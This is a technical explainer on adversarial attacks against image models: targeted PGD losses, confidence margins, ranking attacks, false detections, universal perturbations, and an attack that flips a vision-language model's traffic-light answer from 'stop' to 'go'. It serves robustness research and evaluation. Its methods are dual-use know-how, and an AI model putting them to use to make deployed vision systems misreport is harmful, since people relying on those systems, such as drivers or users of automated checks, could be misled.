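Scionis and colleagues reduce the computation needed to combine attacks. They count every forward or backward pass as a query, limit the total, and add attacks one at a time according to how much each improves the result per query. They give some attacks only 100 or 200 queries, because more would rarely improve the perturbations those attacks find. Under the L2 norm, a combination limited to 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of 13 defences that were not used to choose the combination. Under L∞, the norm most tests use, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13. The scores compare each attack with the best result from a fixed pool of attacks, so a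 smaller perturbation may exist even when a score is high.

Researchers with less computing power often shorten the test instead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of the default 100 and a fixed quarter of the test images. It argues that the attack usually succeeds early on vulnerable images and that extra steps add little on robust ones. Doldo and colleagues agree about most images but report that some need thousands of steps. Using fewer steps can only raise the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. Using a quarter of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images adds a sampling error of up to about 2 percentage points in either direction, which is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

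Lower numerical precision also saves time, but it can weaken an attack even when the stated settings stay the same. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that attacks on CLIP, a model trained on matched images and captions, were significantly stronger with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers. This is probably because very small gradient entries round to zero in 16 bits. Zero has no sign, so the attack leaves those pixels unchanged.

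## Making the classifier report an object that is not there

To make a classifier report an ostrich, the attacker lowers the loss for "ostrich" instead of raising the loss for the current label. In PGD, this changes one sign and the class named in the loss:

δ ← P(δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ, t))),

where t is the target class. The step size, projection, clipping and restarts stay as they were, but the attack now succeeds only if the label is t. The attacker also has to choose a loss, and the common choices treat the other classes very differently.

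### What the loss does to the other classes

The earlier photograph has logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for ostrich. By the chain rule, the input gradient of any loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the three logits. The weights show how strongly a step pushes each logit up (+) or down (−). The last column assumes the attack has already brought the logits to 2, 2 and 7.

| Quantity the attacker minimises | Push on dog, cat, ostrich at the start | Push once ostrich leads by 5 |
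|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for ostrich | −0.84, −0.11, +0.96 | −0.01, −0.01, +0.01 |
| Minus the ostrich logit | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, +1 |
| Margin loss with κ = 4 | −1, 0, +1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Cross-entropy pushes every class except "ostrich" down in proportion to its current probability, so most of the downward push falls on "dog". The gradient shrinks as the probability of "ostrich" approaches 1, but PGD uses only the signs of its entries, so it keeps taking full steps unless the entries become small enough to round to zero.

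An attack that only maximizes the target logit ignores the logits of the other classes. A pixel change that adds 0.1 to the ostrich logit and 0.3 to the dog logit improves this objective, although it widens the dog logit's lead. The attack can raise the ostrich logit from 1 to 6 and still fail because the dog logit has risen from 4 to 7.

The margin loss is the targeted form of the Carlini–Wagner loss:

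max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ).

The loss raises the target class's score and lowers that of the highest-scoring other class, with equal weight. If a different class becomes the strongest rival, the loss lowers that class's score instead. Once the target leads by κ, the loss is flat, so the optimiser in a minimum-size attack can work mainly on shrinking the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this as the advantage over cross-entropy.

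*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared seven losses in 1,000 attacks on MNIST digits. With random targets, the margin loss succeeded every time, with perturbations averaging 3.47 in L2 norm. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its perturbations averaged 4.35, about a quarter more. The paper calls cross-entropy the worst performer, which is true only among the losses that never failed. A margin loss computed on probabilities instead of logits succeeded in 44% of attacks.

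The softmax explains most of that failure. When the target's probability is tiny, changing a pixel barely alters it, so the attacker needs a huge constant c for the search to make progress. Near the boundary, the probability responds strongly to pixel changes, and the same c far outweighs the penalty on the perturbation's size. For one of the probability-based losses, the best c averaged 10⁶. The logarithm in cross-entropy cancels this flatness, leaving a weight close to 1 on the target logit.

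Untargeted cross-entropy lacks this protection. Raising the "dog" loss puts a weight of only 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 on the dog logit, and if the model gave "dog" a probability of 99.99%, the weight would be 0.0001. According to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), Carlini and Wagner dropped cross-entropy because of such vanishing gradients. The targeted version of AutoAttack instead uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides one difference between logits by another, so multiplying every logit by the same number does not change the loss.

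### The confidence setting

With κ = 0, the finished image lies just across the decision boundary, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that any slight change may undo the attack. Saving the image makes such a change because it normally rounds the pixel values to whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded their images before counting successes. When rounding weakened an attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed.

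A larger κ requires the attack to succeed by a wider margin, which usually takes a larger perturbation. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) tried values of 0.01, 1 and infinity. At infinity, the loss never goes flat, so the attack keeps widening the margin.

κ also controls the reported confidence. If the target leads every other logit by κ in a model with L classes, its probability is at least

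e^κ / (e^κ + L − 1).

If an attack makes the target class's logit exceed every other logit by at least κ = 10, a model with 1,000 classes gives the target a softmax probability of at least 95.7%. A confidence of 96% in "ostrich" may therefore reflect only the attacker's choice of κ. Even without an attacker, the classifier has no output for "none of these", so it assigns every image to one of its classes.

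Carlini and Wagner made a classifier report digits in an entirely black image. They computed a small perturbation for each of the ten digits, and the model reported each digit, although none was recognisable to the eye. The digit 1 needed no perturbation because the model already labelled the black image "1".

An alarm for low-confidence predictions is therefore a poor defence. Borji set such an alarm to go off on 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. It flagged 53% of images from an unrelated set of house-number photographs, but none of the images that PGD had altered.

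### Why a named target costs more

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can end in any of 999 wrong classes, so it can push the image across the nearest decision boundary. A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, which can't be closer than the nearest wrong class and is usually farther away. The nearest wrong class is often similar to the correct one. For a photograph of a redshank, a wading bird, ResNet-50 ranked three other wading birds just below the correct class: ruddy turnstone, red-backed sandpiper and dowitcher. An untargeted attack may therefore only change the label from one wading bird to another.

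Carlini and Wagner measured the difference on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 images it had labelled correctly. The sizes are averages over successful attacks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | "Least likely" target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM: success | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Repeated sign steps: success | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Repeated sign steps: L∞ size | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
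| Carlini–Wagner: success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner: L∞ size | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Carlini–Wagner: L2 size | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

FGSM failed on 98% of random targets even though the researchers let it use any step size. A single straight step can easily leave the region of the current class, but it rarely lands in the region of one chosen class out of 999. Recomputing the gradient along the way solved nearly all of this problem.

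The remaining drawback of naming a target is that it takes a larger perturbation, though still a small one in absolute terms. Inception v3 receives 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so an L2 norm of 2.22 spread evenly over them would change each by about 1 step out of 255. The paper's own averages do not support its claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value is enough to produce any desired label. Flipping that bit changes a value by 0.0039, while random targets needed an average of 0.006.

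### Similar, random and least likely targets

The class with the lowest score looks like the hardest target, but the score is only half of the calculation. Under the linear approximation that DeepFool uses, the smallest L2 perturbation that brings target t level with the current class y has size

(z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖₂,

where z stands for a logit. Cat trails dog by 2 in the example and ostrich trails by 3. If the gap between ostrich and dog closes twice as fast per unit of pixel change, ostrich is at a distance of 1.5 and cat at 2, so the less likely class is the easier target. A similar class usually starts with a small gap, but changes that raise its logit may raise the current class's logit as well, which makes the gap slow to close.

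Measurements with a newer attack suggest that the difference in slope matters a great deal. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) attacked four ImageNet classifiers with random targets and then with each image's least likely class. Success rates for a single target differed by at most 1.3 percentage points between the two kinds, which supports the paper's conclusion that the least likely class is no harder to target. But that conclusion is slightly wrong about perturbation size, because the least likely class needed an L2 norm 9% to 21% larger, depending on the model. On all four models, the hardest of five random targets needed a larger perturbation on average than the least likely class.

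These increases are small compared with the one in the table for Inception v3, where the norm more than doubled between the random and "least likely" columns. The "least likely" heading may be misleading, because Carlini and Wagner write that they tried 100 random classes on ImageNet and reported the hardest, which need not be the class with the lowest score. Their figures for CIFAR-10 are unambiguous because they tried all nine wrong classes. The average L2 norm was 0.17 for the easiest class, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. FGSM's success rates for the same three cases were 99%, 51% and 1%.

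A tester should therefore report how the targets were chosen, and should not assume that the least likely class is the worst case. Choosing targets well also saves computation in untargeted tests, which often run a targeted attack on several promising classes. In 2024, *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* introduced a way of choosing targets that assumes the network is almost linear over medium distances. The paper reports that the method succeeded on every CIFAR-100 and ImageNet image where AutoAttack did, succeeded on some others, and ran five times faster.

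### Controlling the whole ranking

Many systems use more than the top label. A search engine may show ten results, and a simple check may compare the top two labels. Paniagua and colleagues developed RisingAttacK to control the top K predictions and their order. For a photograph of a dog, an attacker might try to make the classifier rank car first, tree second and table third.

The attack relies on the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each logit and one column for each pixel value. Each row is the input gradient of one logit. The full matrix for a 1,000-class model and a 224×224 colour image would have about 150 million entries, so RisingAttacK keeps the K target logits and the 5K highest others, and merges the rest into one smooth maximum. A single target needs 7 rows and 30 targets need 181. Each round then has four steps:

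1. Compute the reduced Jacobian at the current image and use it to predict how any small pixel change would move the logits.
2. Write the desired order as a list of inequalities: the first target's logit must exceed the second's, the second's must exceed the third's, and so on down to the remaining classes.
3. Split the matrix of these inequalities into its singular vectors. The right singular vectors are image-sized patterns at right angles to one another, and each has a singular value that says how strongly it moves the gaps between logits.
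4. Find the weighted sum of these patterns that has the smallest L2 norm and is predicted to give the right order. Cap the largest 0.5% of the pixel changes, clip the result to valid values and start the next round from there.

While the order is still wrong, the attack looks for the smallest step from the current altered image. Once the order is right, it tries to shrink the total change from the original photograph.

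With one inequality, the pattern is the gradient of the gap between two logits, and the step is the same as DeepFool's. With more than one, the patterns span the same set of images as the gradients of all the gaps. The paper's title describes a fact of linear algebra more than a discovery about neural networks, because the smallest solution to a list of linear inequalities is always some combination of their gradients.

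The derivation is also weak where it multiplies both sides of the list of inequalities by a rotation matrix. Such a matrix generally contains negative numbers, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the simplified problem is not equivalent to the original. This doesn't invalidate the success rates, because they count images that the network actually ranked in the requested order.

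The linear prediction is accurate only over short distances, so the attack needs many rounds. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measured how closely adversarial perturbations align with the strongest singular vector of the Jacobian at the original image, and found that the alignment weakens as the perturbation grows.

Paniagua and colleagues tested RisingAttacK on 1,000 images, one per ImageNet class, with five random target lists for each. They compared it with QuadAttacK, an earlier method that solves for the desired order in the network's last hidden layer and then searches for pixels that produce it. The table gives success rates after 60 steps, with RisingAttacK first and QuadAttacK second.

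| Model | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% / 100.0% | 95.6% / 99.7% | 83.1% / 83.4% | 66.4% / 20.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.9% / 100.0% | 98.1% / 83.4% | 40.7% / 0% |
| ViT-B | 93.9% / 100.0% | 57.1% / 99.8% | 98.6% / 78.3% | 95.3% / 32.7% |
| DeiT-B | 97.9% / 100.0% | 99.9% / 99.8% | 99.6% / 96.1% | 51.5% / 6.4% |

The paper reports that RisingAttacK consistently outperforms QuadAttacK. This holds for a combined score, the ratio of the success rates multiplied by the average ratio of the perturbation sizes. RisingAttacK's perturbations are much smaller. With one target on ResNet-50, their average L2 norm was 0.61, against 1.44 for QuadAttacK. (The paper's tables print these numbers under "L1", but the L1 and L2 headings must be swapped, since an L1 norm is never smaller than the L2 norm of the same change.) On ViT-B with five targets,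 RisingAttacK failed on 43% of attempts and QuadAttacK on almost none, but RisingAttacK still led on the combined score by 1.76 to 1. An attacker who mainly needs the attack to work would choose QuadAttacK in that case.

RisingAttacK is clearly better for long lists of targets, but it is slow. With 30 targets on ViT-B, it took 43 seconds per image, while QuadAttacK took 5. RisingAttacK's average L∞ norm stayed below 8/255 for up to 20 targets on ResNet-50 and DeiT-B, 15 on ViT-B and 10 on DenseNet-121.

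With long lists of targets, the effect of choosing the least likely classes unexpectedly depended on the model. When the targets were each image's 30 lowest-scoring classes instead of 30 random ones, the success rate rose from 51.5% to 98.5% on DeiT-B but fell from 66.4% to 53.4% on ResNet-50.

NC State's announcement of the research describes hiding or changing cars, pedestrians and stop signs. The published experiments used ordinary ImageNet photographs and gave the attacker control of every pixel, so they do not show what the method could do to a vehicle's cameras.

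### Images that keep the label and lose the object

A classifier can also report an object that the picture never showed or no longer shows. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced "fooling images" using evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies images and keeps those with the highest scores. A network classified the images with high confidence, but people could not recognise anything in them.

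Borji's reversed form of PGD starts from a real photograph instead and forces the image away from the original while keeping the label. Earlier researchers had shown that this works and had assumed that people would no longer recognise the result, an assumption Borji tested.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18. The largest required distance was an L2 norm of 16, equivalent to changing every value by about 74 steps out of 255. Five people looked at the altered images one at a time and chose a class or "cannot tell". Nobody saw the same photograph at two distances. For comparison, they also judged photographs with random noise of the same L2 norm.

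| L2 distance | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, altered images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People, altered images | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| People, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 5% |
| Second network, altered images | 93% | 96.5% | 80% | 64% | 48.5% |
| Second network, random noise | 93% | 54% | 20% | 15% | 14.5% |

The 8% comes from only 12 judgements, but the gap between people and the model is too large to be due to chance. The pilot is far too small to show whether the optimised pattern hides an object better or worse than plain noise. People did about equally badly with both, so the pattern may hinder them only by obscuring the photograph.

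The second network, a VGG-11 that was not used to compute the images, still recognised nearly half of the altered images at the largest distance, against 14.5% of the noisy ones. Some evidence of the object therefore survives in a form that another network can use. This distinguishes the altered images from the fooling images of 2015, which did not begin as photographs of the object. The result was reversed on ImageNet photographs, where CLIP recognised 33% of the most heavily altered images and 61% of those with equally strong noise.

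Detectors based on the model's confidence flagged none of the altered CIFAR-10 images. A detector that measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of normal images flagged all of them, but when Borji added a small penalty on that distance to the attack's loss, it flagged none and the attack still succeeded on every image. Adversarial training did not help either. A model that withstood ordinary PGD on 45% of images kept its label on all the altered images, as expected, since adversarial training teaches a model to keep its label when the pixels change.

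### Boxes around nothing

An object detector reports where things are as well as what they are. A typical detector scores thousands of candidate boxes, keeps those whose score passes a threshold, and deletes any that largely overlap a higher-scoring one. Most candidates cover background and receive low scores.

To fabricate an object, the attacker picks one or more background candidates and raises their scores above the detection threshold. If s is a candidate's score for "person" and τ is the threshold, a suitable loss to minimize is the sum of max(τ − s, 0) over the chosen candidates. This works like a margin loss, except that the score has to exceed a fixed threshold instead of another class's score. Suppose the detector turns raw scores into probabilities with a logistic function and keeps anything above 0.5. A candidate over empty road with a raw score of −4 has a probability of 1.8%,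 and the attack has to raise its raw score above 0.

The difficulty depends on how specific the false detection must be. If a false box anywhere will do, the attacker can choose from thousands of candidates the one closest to the threshold. Making the detector report a person at a particular spot is more like a targeted attack on a classifier, and the attacker may need extra terms in the loss to set the size of the box and leave the real detections unchanged. Neighbouring candidates share many pixels, so their scores tend to rise together, but the detector can reduce them to a single convincing box when it removes overlaps.

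To measure this attack on an object detector, a tester has to count the boxes that match no real object, because a classifier's targeted success rate has no direct equivalent. The tester also has to state the score threshold and the overlap required for a match. Lowering the score threshold produces more false boxes even on unaltered images, so the same count on those images is needed as a baseline.

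### When the label is a text answer

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and produces a text answer. It writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary at each step. For the first token, the model is in effect a classifier with one class per token in the vocabulary.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates the attack on PaliGemma 2, a model with public weights. Given a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model answers "stop". The attacker knows the question but can change only the picture. The loss is the logit of "stop" minus the logit of "go", and PGD lowers it in 20 steps.

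| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

"Go" overtook "stop" by step 8. About four fifths of the total swing between steps 4 and 20 came from the fall of "stop", which a loss that only raised "go" would not have rewarded. By the end, the model gave "go" about 3,400 times the probability of "stop".

This loss compares only two tokens, so a third token could still have a higher logit than both. A full margin loss would compare the target with the highest-scoring other token in the vocabulary. The demonstration relies on greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely token. If the model samples its answers instead, the attacker needs the target to lead by a wide margin, which κ can provide. For a longer answer, the attacker can sum the cross-entropy of each wanted token given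 the earlier ones.

The model can give more answers than an ordinary classifier, so an attacker has more targets to choose from. NVIDIA repeated the attack with "eject" as the target and got that answer, although the question offered only "stop" and "go". The demonstration covers one picture and one question, so it shows that the method can work on this kind of model but not how often it succeeds. A developer whose program acts on the model's answer still has to decide how the program should handle an unexpected word.

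## Learning one pattern that works on many images

The attacks described so far start afresh for every picture, whereas an attacker computes a universal perturbation only once, from a set of training images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea. They set two conditions on the pattern δ:

- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the pattern stays within the budget;
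- P(C(x + δ) ≠ C(x)) ≥ r, so a randomly drawn image x changes its label with at least the probability r that the attacker wants.

In the targeted form, the classifier must also assign one chosen label t to the altered images, so that C(x + δ) = t for most images x. Neither form requires the pattern to work on every image, so universal attacks are measured by their success rate.

### Two images, one pattern

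In a linear classifier with two classes, the best pattern for one image is also the best for all the others. A neural network's gradient differs from image to image, so a shared pattern has to be a compromise.

The four-pixel example shows the drawback of this compromise. The original image, A, has weights (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, −0.4) and a starting score of −0.05. Near another image, B, the weights are (0.1, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2) and the starting score is −0.03. The average of the two gradients is (0.2, −0.3, 0.1, −0.3), so the signed step raises the first and third pixels and lowers the second and fourth.

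| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Gain from the image's own best pattern, ε = 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.04 |
| Gain from the shared pattern, ε = 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.016 |
| Score with the shared pattern | +0.006 | −0.014 |
| ε above which the shared pattern flips the label | 0.036 | 0.075 |

Image B starts closer to the boundary than image A, and its own best pattern would flip it at any ε above 0.03. The shared pattern flips B only when ε is above 0.075, about 19 steps out of 255. The difference comes entirely from the third pixel, which has to go up to flip A and down to flip B. A has the larger weight at that pixel, so the average takes A's sign.

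The two images need opposite changes to the third pixel, so moving it by the full budget is wasteful. With ε = 0.05, about 13 steps out of 255, the pattern (+0.05, −0.05, +0.013, −0.05) flips both images because it changes the third pixel only slightly. It adds 0.0515 to A's score and 0.0311 to B's. No pattern can flip both images with a budget below about 0.048, so sharing a pattern requires a larger budget than attacking each image separately. Taking the sign of the average gradient raises the required budget further, but an attacker can reduce this extra amount by going back to the images that have not flipped yet.

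*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a different use for a single shared pattern, which people can add to their pictures to stop AI tools from editing them. It notes that shared patterns are more prone to visible artefacts than patterns made for one image.

### Adding up the smallest changes

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deals with one image at a time:

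1. Start with δ = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Add δ to the next image. If the label already changes, skip the image.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from the altered image to find the smallest extra change that takes it across the nearest decision boundary.
4. Add this change to δ, and project δ back into the budget.
5. After each pass through the set, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached the required level, and make another pass if it has not.

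Suppose the attacker applies this method to images A and B with ε = 0.05. For A, DeepFool finds the same step as before, (+0.028, −0.019, +0.046, −0.037), which brings A's score to zero. With this pattern, B's score is still −0.026, so DeepFool adds (+0.009, −0.035, −0.026, −0.018). The total exceeds the budget at the second and fourth pixels, so the projection cuts both back to −0.05. At the end of the first pass, A has just flipped, with a score of +0.001, and B's score has risen from −0.030 to −0.002. The change to the third pixel has fallen from +0.046 to +0.020, close to the +0.013 that works for both images.

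The algorithm compares the model's label for each perturbed image with its label for the original image, so the attacker does not need to know the true labels. It looks for any universal perturbation that fits the budget, not the smallest one. Shuffling the training images gives a different perturbation each time. The researchers computed five for GoogLeNet in this way and compared their directions on a measure where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. No pair scored above 0.1. A defender who learns to recognise one universal perturbation has therefore dealt with only one of many.

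Each pattern was computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images, an average of ten per class, and then tested by adding it to 50,000 validation images not used to compute it. The table shows the share of images whose predicted label changed. The networks date from 2015 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones.

| Network | L∞ limit of 10, training images | L∞ limit of 10, unseen images | L2 limit of 2,000, unseen images |
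|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 88.5% |

Both limits are on the scale from 0 to 255. Under the L∞ limit, the patterns' fooling rates on unseen images were within 1.9 percentage points of those on the training images. An L2 norm of 2,000, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, changes each value by about 5 steps. The L2 limit gave a fooling rate 12 points higher than the L∞ limit on VGG-16, but about 8 points lower on CaffeNet. A network's vulnerability under one norm therefore does not reliably predict its vulnerability under the other, even for the same algorithm.

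At an L2 norm of 2,000, random patterns changed CaffeNet's predicted labels for only 10% of the validation images, compared with about 85% for the universal perturbation. The researchers estimate that a random pattern would need a norm of around 20,000 to fool CaffeNet on most images.

The attacker can also use far fewer training images. A pattern learned from 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images, compared with 78.9% for one learned from 10,000. The 500-image pattern worked on many kinds of object missing from its training set.

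One pattern can work on many images because different images need similar changes to fool the classifier. In the four-pixel example, A and B need changes of the same sign at three of the four pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for similar overlap in CaffeNet by computing the smallest change that takes each of a large number of images to the decision boundary. A small set of directions accounted for most of these changes. A random combination of the 100 most important directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of a separate set of images, almost four times the rate for a fully random pattern of the same size.

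### Averaging gradients towards one target

The 2016 algorithm leaves the new label to chance, although most of the altered images ended up with one of a few labels. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, let the attacker choose the label. Their algorithm resembles the ordinary training of a neural network, except that the parameters stay fixed and only the pattern changes:

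1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Draw 32 training images at random and add δ to each.
3. For each altered image, compute the gradient of the loss for the target class, and average the 32 gradients.
4. Update δ with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step for each entry according to the size of its recent gradients.
5. Rescale δ so that its norm equals ε.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 1,000 rounds in all.

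The gradient with respect to the pattern equals the input gradient at the altered image because the pattern is added to the pixels. The procedure takes about 32,000 forward and backward passes. Each round uses 32 images, whereas the 2016 algorithm runs DeepFool on a single image before every update.

Adam's first step moves every entry by almost the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The rescaling then stretches the result to the full budget, so the first round gives almost exactly the signed average from the example of A and B. The remaining rounds improve on it. The published rescaling also differs from the projection in PGD, which shrinks only the entries that exceed the L∞ budget, while the rescaling shrinks the whole pattern in proportion.

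#### The choice of loss

Zhang and colleagues compared several losses and argued that cross-entropy gives lower success rates because it involves the logits of all the classes. A loss that only raises the target logit avoids this but has no stopping point, so the attack can keep raising that logit on images the model already assigns to the target class. With the margin loss, an image whose target logit already exceeds all the others by at least κ contributes nothing to the average gradient, so the rest of the batch determines the next step. The 2016 algorithm similarly skips images whose labels have already changed.

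The margin loss lowers the highest non-target logit, which helps when attacking a single image. In a batch, however, that logit may be "dog" for one picture and "teapot" for another, so part of the pattern is used to lower logits that matter for only a few images. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the highest non-target logit as a constant when computing the gradient, but still compare it with the target logit to decide when to stop.

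They tested the losses with "sea lion" as the target and an L∞ limit of 10 out of 255. Each cell gives the fooling rate, then the targeted success rate, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Target logit only | Margin loss | Margin loss, rival held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.2% / 47.1% | 90.2% / 57.6% | 90.5% / 49.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 71.6% / 56.9% | 71.7% / 57.9% | 73.0% / 58.4% |
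| VGG-16 | 91.0% / 79.0% | 90.1% / 80.3% | 93.5% / 82.8% |
| VGG-19 | 90.8% / 73.1% | 88.2% / 75.5% | 92.7% / 72.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.1% / 69.1% | 80.2% / 71.4% | 81.3% / 70.6% |

One pattern made VGG-16 classify about 83% of pictures as a sea lion, and ResNet-152 about 71%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their own loss generally does best, and it did produce the highest fooling rate on all five networks. But the attack is meant to raise the targeted rate, and the ordinary margin loss did better on that measure on three of the five. The difference on ResNet-152 is smaller than the variation between runs, but on AlexNet it is 8 percentage points. An attacker who wants a particular label has little reason to prefer the new loss without trying both.

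These rates were high for the time. On Inception v3, Zhang and colleagues reached a targeted rate of 53.4% without using any of the classifier's training images. An earlier method, which trained a second network to generate the pattern, had reached 52%.

### Training on unrelated pictures

Someone who downloads a classifier often gets the parameters without the training data. Zhang and colleagues showed that a targeted universal attack works about as well without that data. They computed patterns for ImageNet classifiers using COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday scenes with labelled objects, and Places365, which contains photographs of places, then tested the patterns on ImageNet pictures. On GoogLeNet, the targeted success rate, averaged over eight target classes, was 59.8% with COCO, 58.9% with VOC and 60.0% with Places365, compared with 59.9% with ImageNet's own training images.

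An analysis of the logits motivated the use of unrelated images. It found that the classifier's output for an altered picture followed the pattern much more closely than it followed the picture. If the pictures act mainly as a varied background, the attacker can replace them with other pictures. The replacements still have to look like photographs, because plain white images and random noise gave worse results.

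Zhang and colleagues' patterns also outperform earlier attacks that used no photographs at all. On VGG-16, they list fooling rates of 47% to 72% for three such attacks and 92% for their own patterns trained on COCO. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) attributes the weakness of such attacks to their training material, typically random noise or artificial jigsaw puzzles, which contains nothing that the network recognises. It proposes drawing training samples from the unfinished pattern combined with noise, and renewing them as the pattern develops. This combination can stand in for a picture with recognisable content because a universal perturbation tends to push a network towards one dominant label.

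Zhang and colleagues write that the attacker has to use the original training set for untargeted patterns, because their loss uses the true class of each picture and an unrelated picture may not belong to any of the classifier's classes. Other losses do not have this restriction. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained untargeted patterns with a loss that needs no labels. When they replaced ImageNet with COCO for training, the average success rate over eight test datasets fell only from 69.2% to 65.4%. They conclude that the choice of dataset does not matter, which is slightly too strong, because the rate on STL10, one of the eight, fell from 46.8% to 37.3%.

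### Vision transformers and CLIP-type models

The networks in the 2016 and 2020 tests were all convolutional networks, which detect small local features and combine them layer by layer. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the image into square patches and compute how each patch relates to all the others. Universal perturbations also work on vision transformers.

In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) tested a vision transformer and two convolutional networks. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate patterns and favours those that cause the most mistakes. Each new pattern takes each pixel value at random from one of two parent patterns, with a few random changes added. The algorithm also penalises patterns whose norm exceeds a limit, which falls from 85 to 35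 during the run. The table shows the models' accuracy on ImageNet before and after an attack with a pattern from the 64th generation.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 81.1% | 58.2% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% | 59% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% | 42% |

The transformer was the most robust, but three models are too few to show that its design was the reason. The limit applies to the norm of the whole pattern, so the figures are not comparable with those for an L∞ limit of 10. They are also weak evidence about the worst case, because the evolutionary algorithm uses only the number of mistakes each pattern causes, while a white-box attacker can get a direction for all 150,528 values from a single backward pass.

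CLIP-type models need a different loss because they have no fixed list of classes. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a caption into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. Training makes the embeddings of matching pictures and captions similar. To use CLIP as a classifier, the user writes one caption per class, such as "an image of a dog", and the predicted class is the one whose caption embedding is most similar to the picture's embedding.

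Huang and colleagues attacked the embeddings directly. For an untargeted pattern, they minimised the average similarity between each picture's embeddings with and without the pattern. For a targeted one, they maximised the average similarity between the altered pictures and a chosen caption. In both cases, they took small steps along the sign of the average gradient and kept the pattern within an L∞ limit of 12 out of 255. The target caption can be any sentence, including one describing something no photograph shows.

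They tested each pattern on nine encoders that they had not used to compute it, seven of them vision transformers of various sizes. A white-box attacker could include the target encoder in the computation, so should do at least as well. On ImageNet, an untargeted pattern computed on a single encoder made the nine models lose an average of 31% of their original accuracy, and one computed on a pool of 64 encoders made them lose 63%. They also tested targeted patterns for ten different sentences. The patterns computed on 64 encoders made the models choose the attacker's sentence for 57% of ImageNet pictures and for 80% on average across eight datasets.

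Using all 64 encoders at every step would take a great deal of computation, so each step uses only a few that the current pattern fools least, with some preference for those the attack has rarely tried. This extends to whole models the earlier idea of concentrating on images that have not flipped. Most of the improvement seems to have come from having a variety of encoders, although Huang and colleagues regard the selection rule as the main reason for the method's success. With a pool of 16 encoders, the rule gave an average untargeted rate of 69.2% and random selection gave 66.9%, while a single fixed encoder gave 48.4%.

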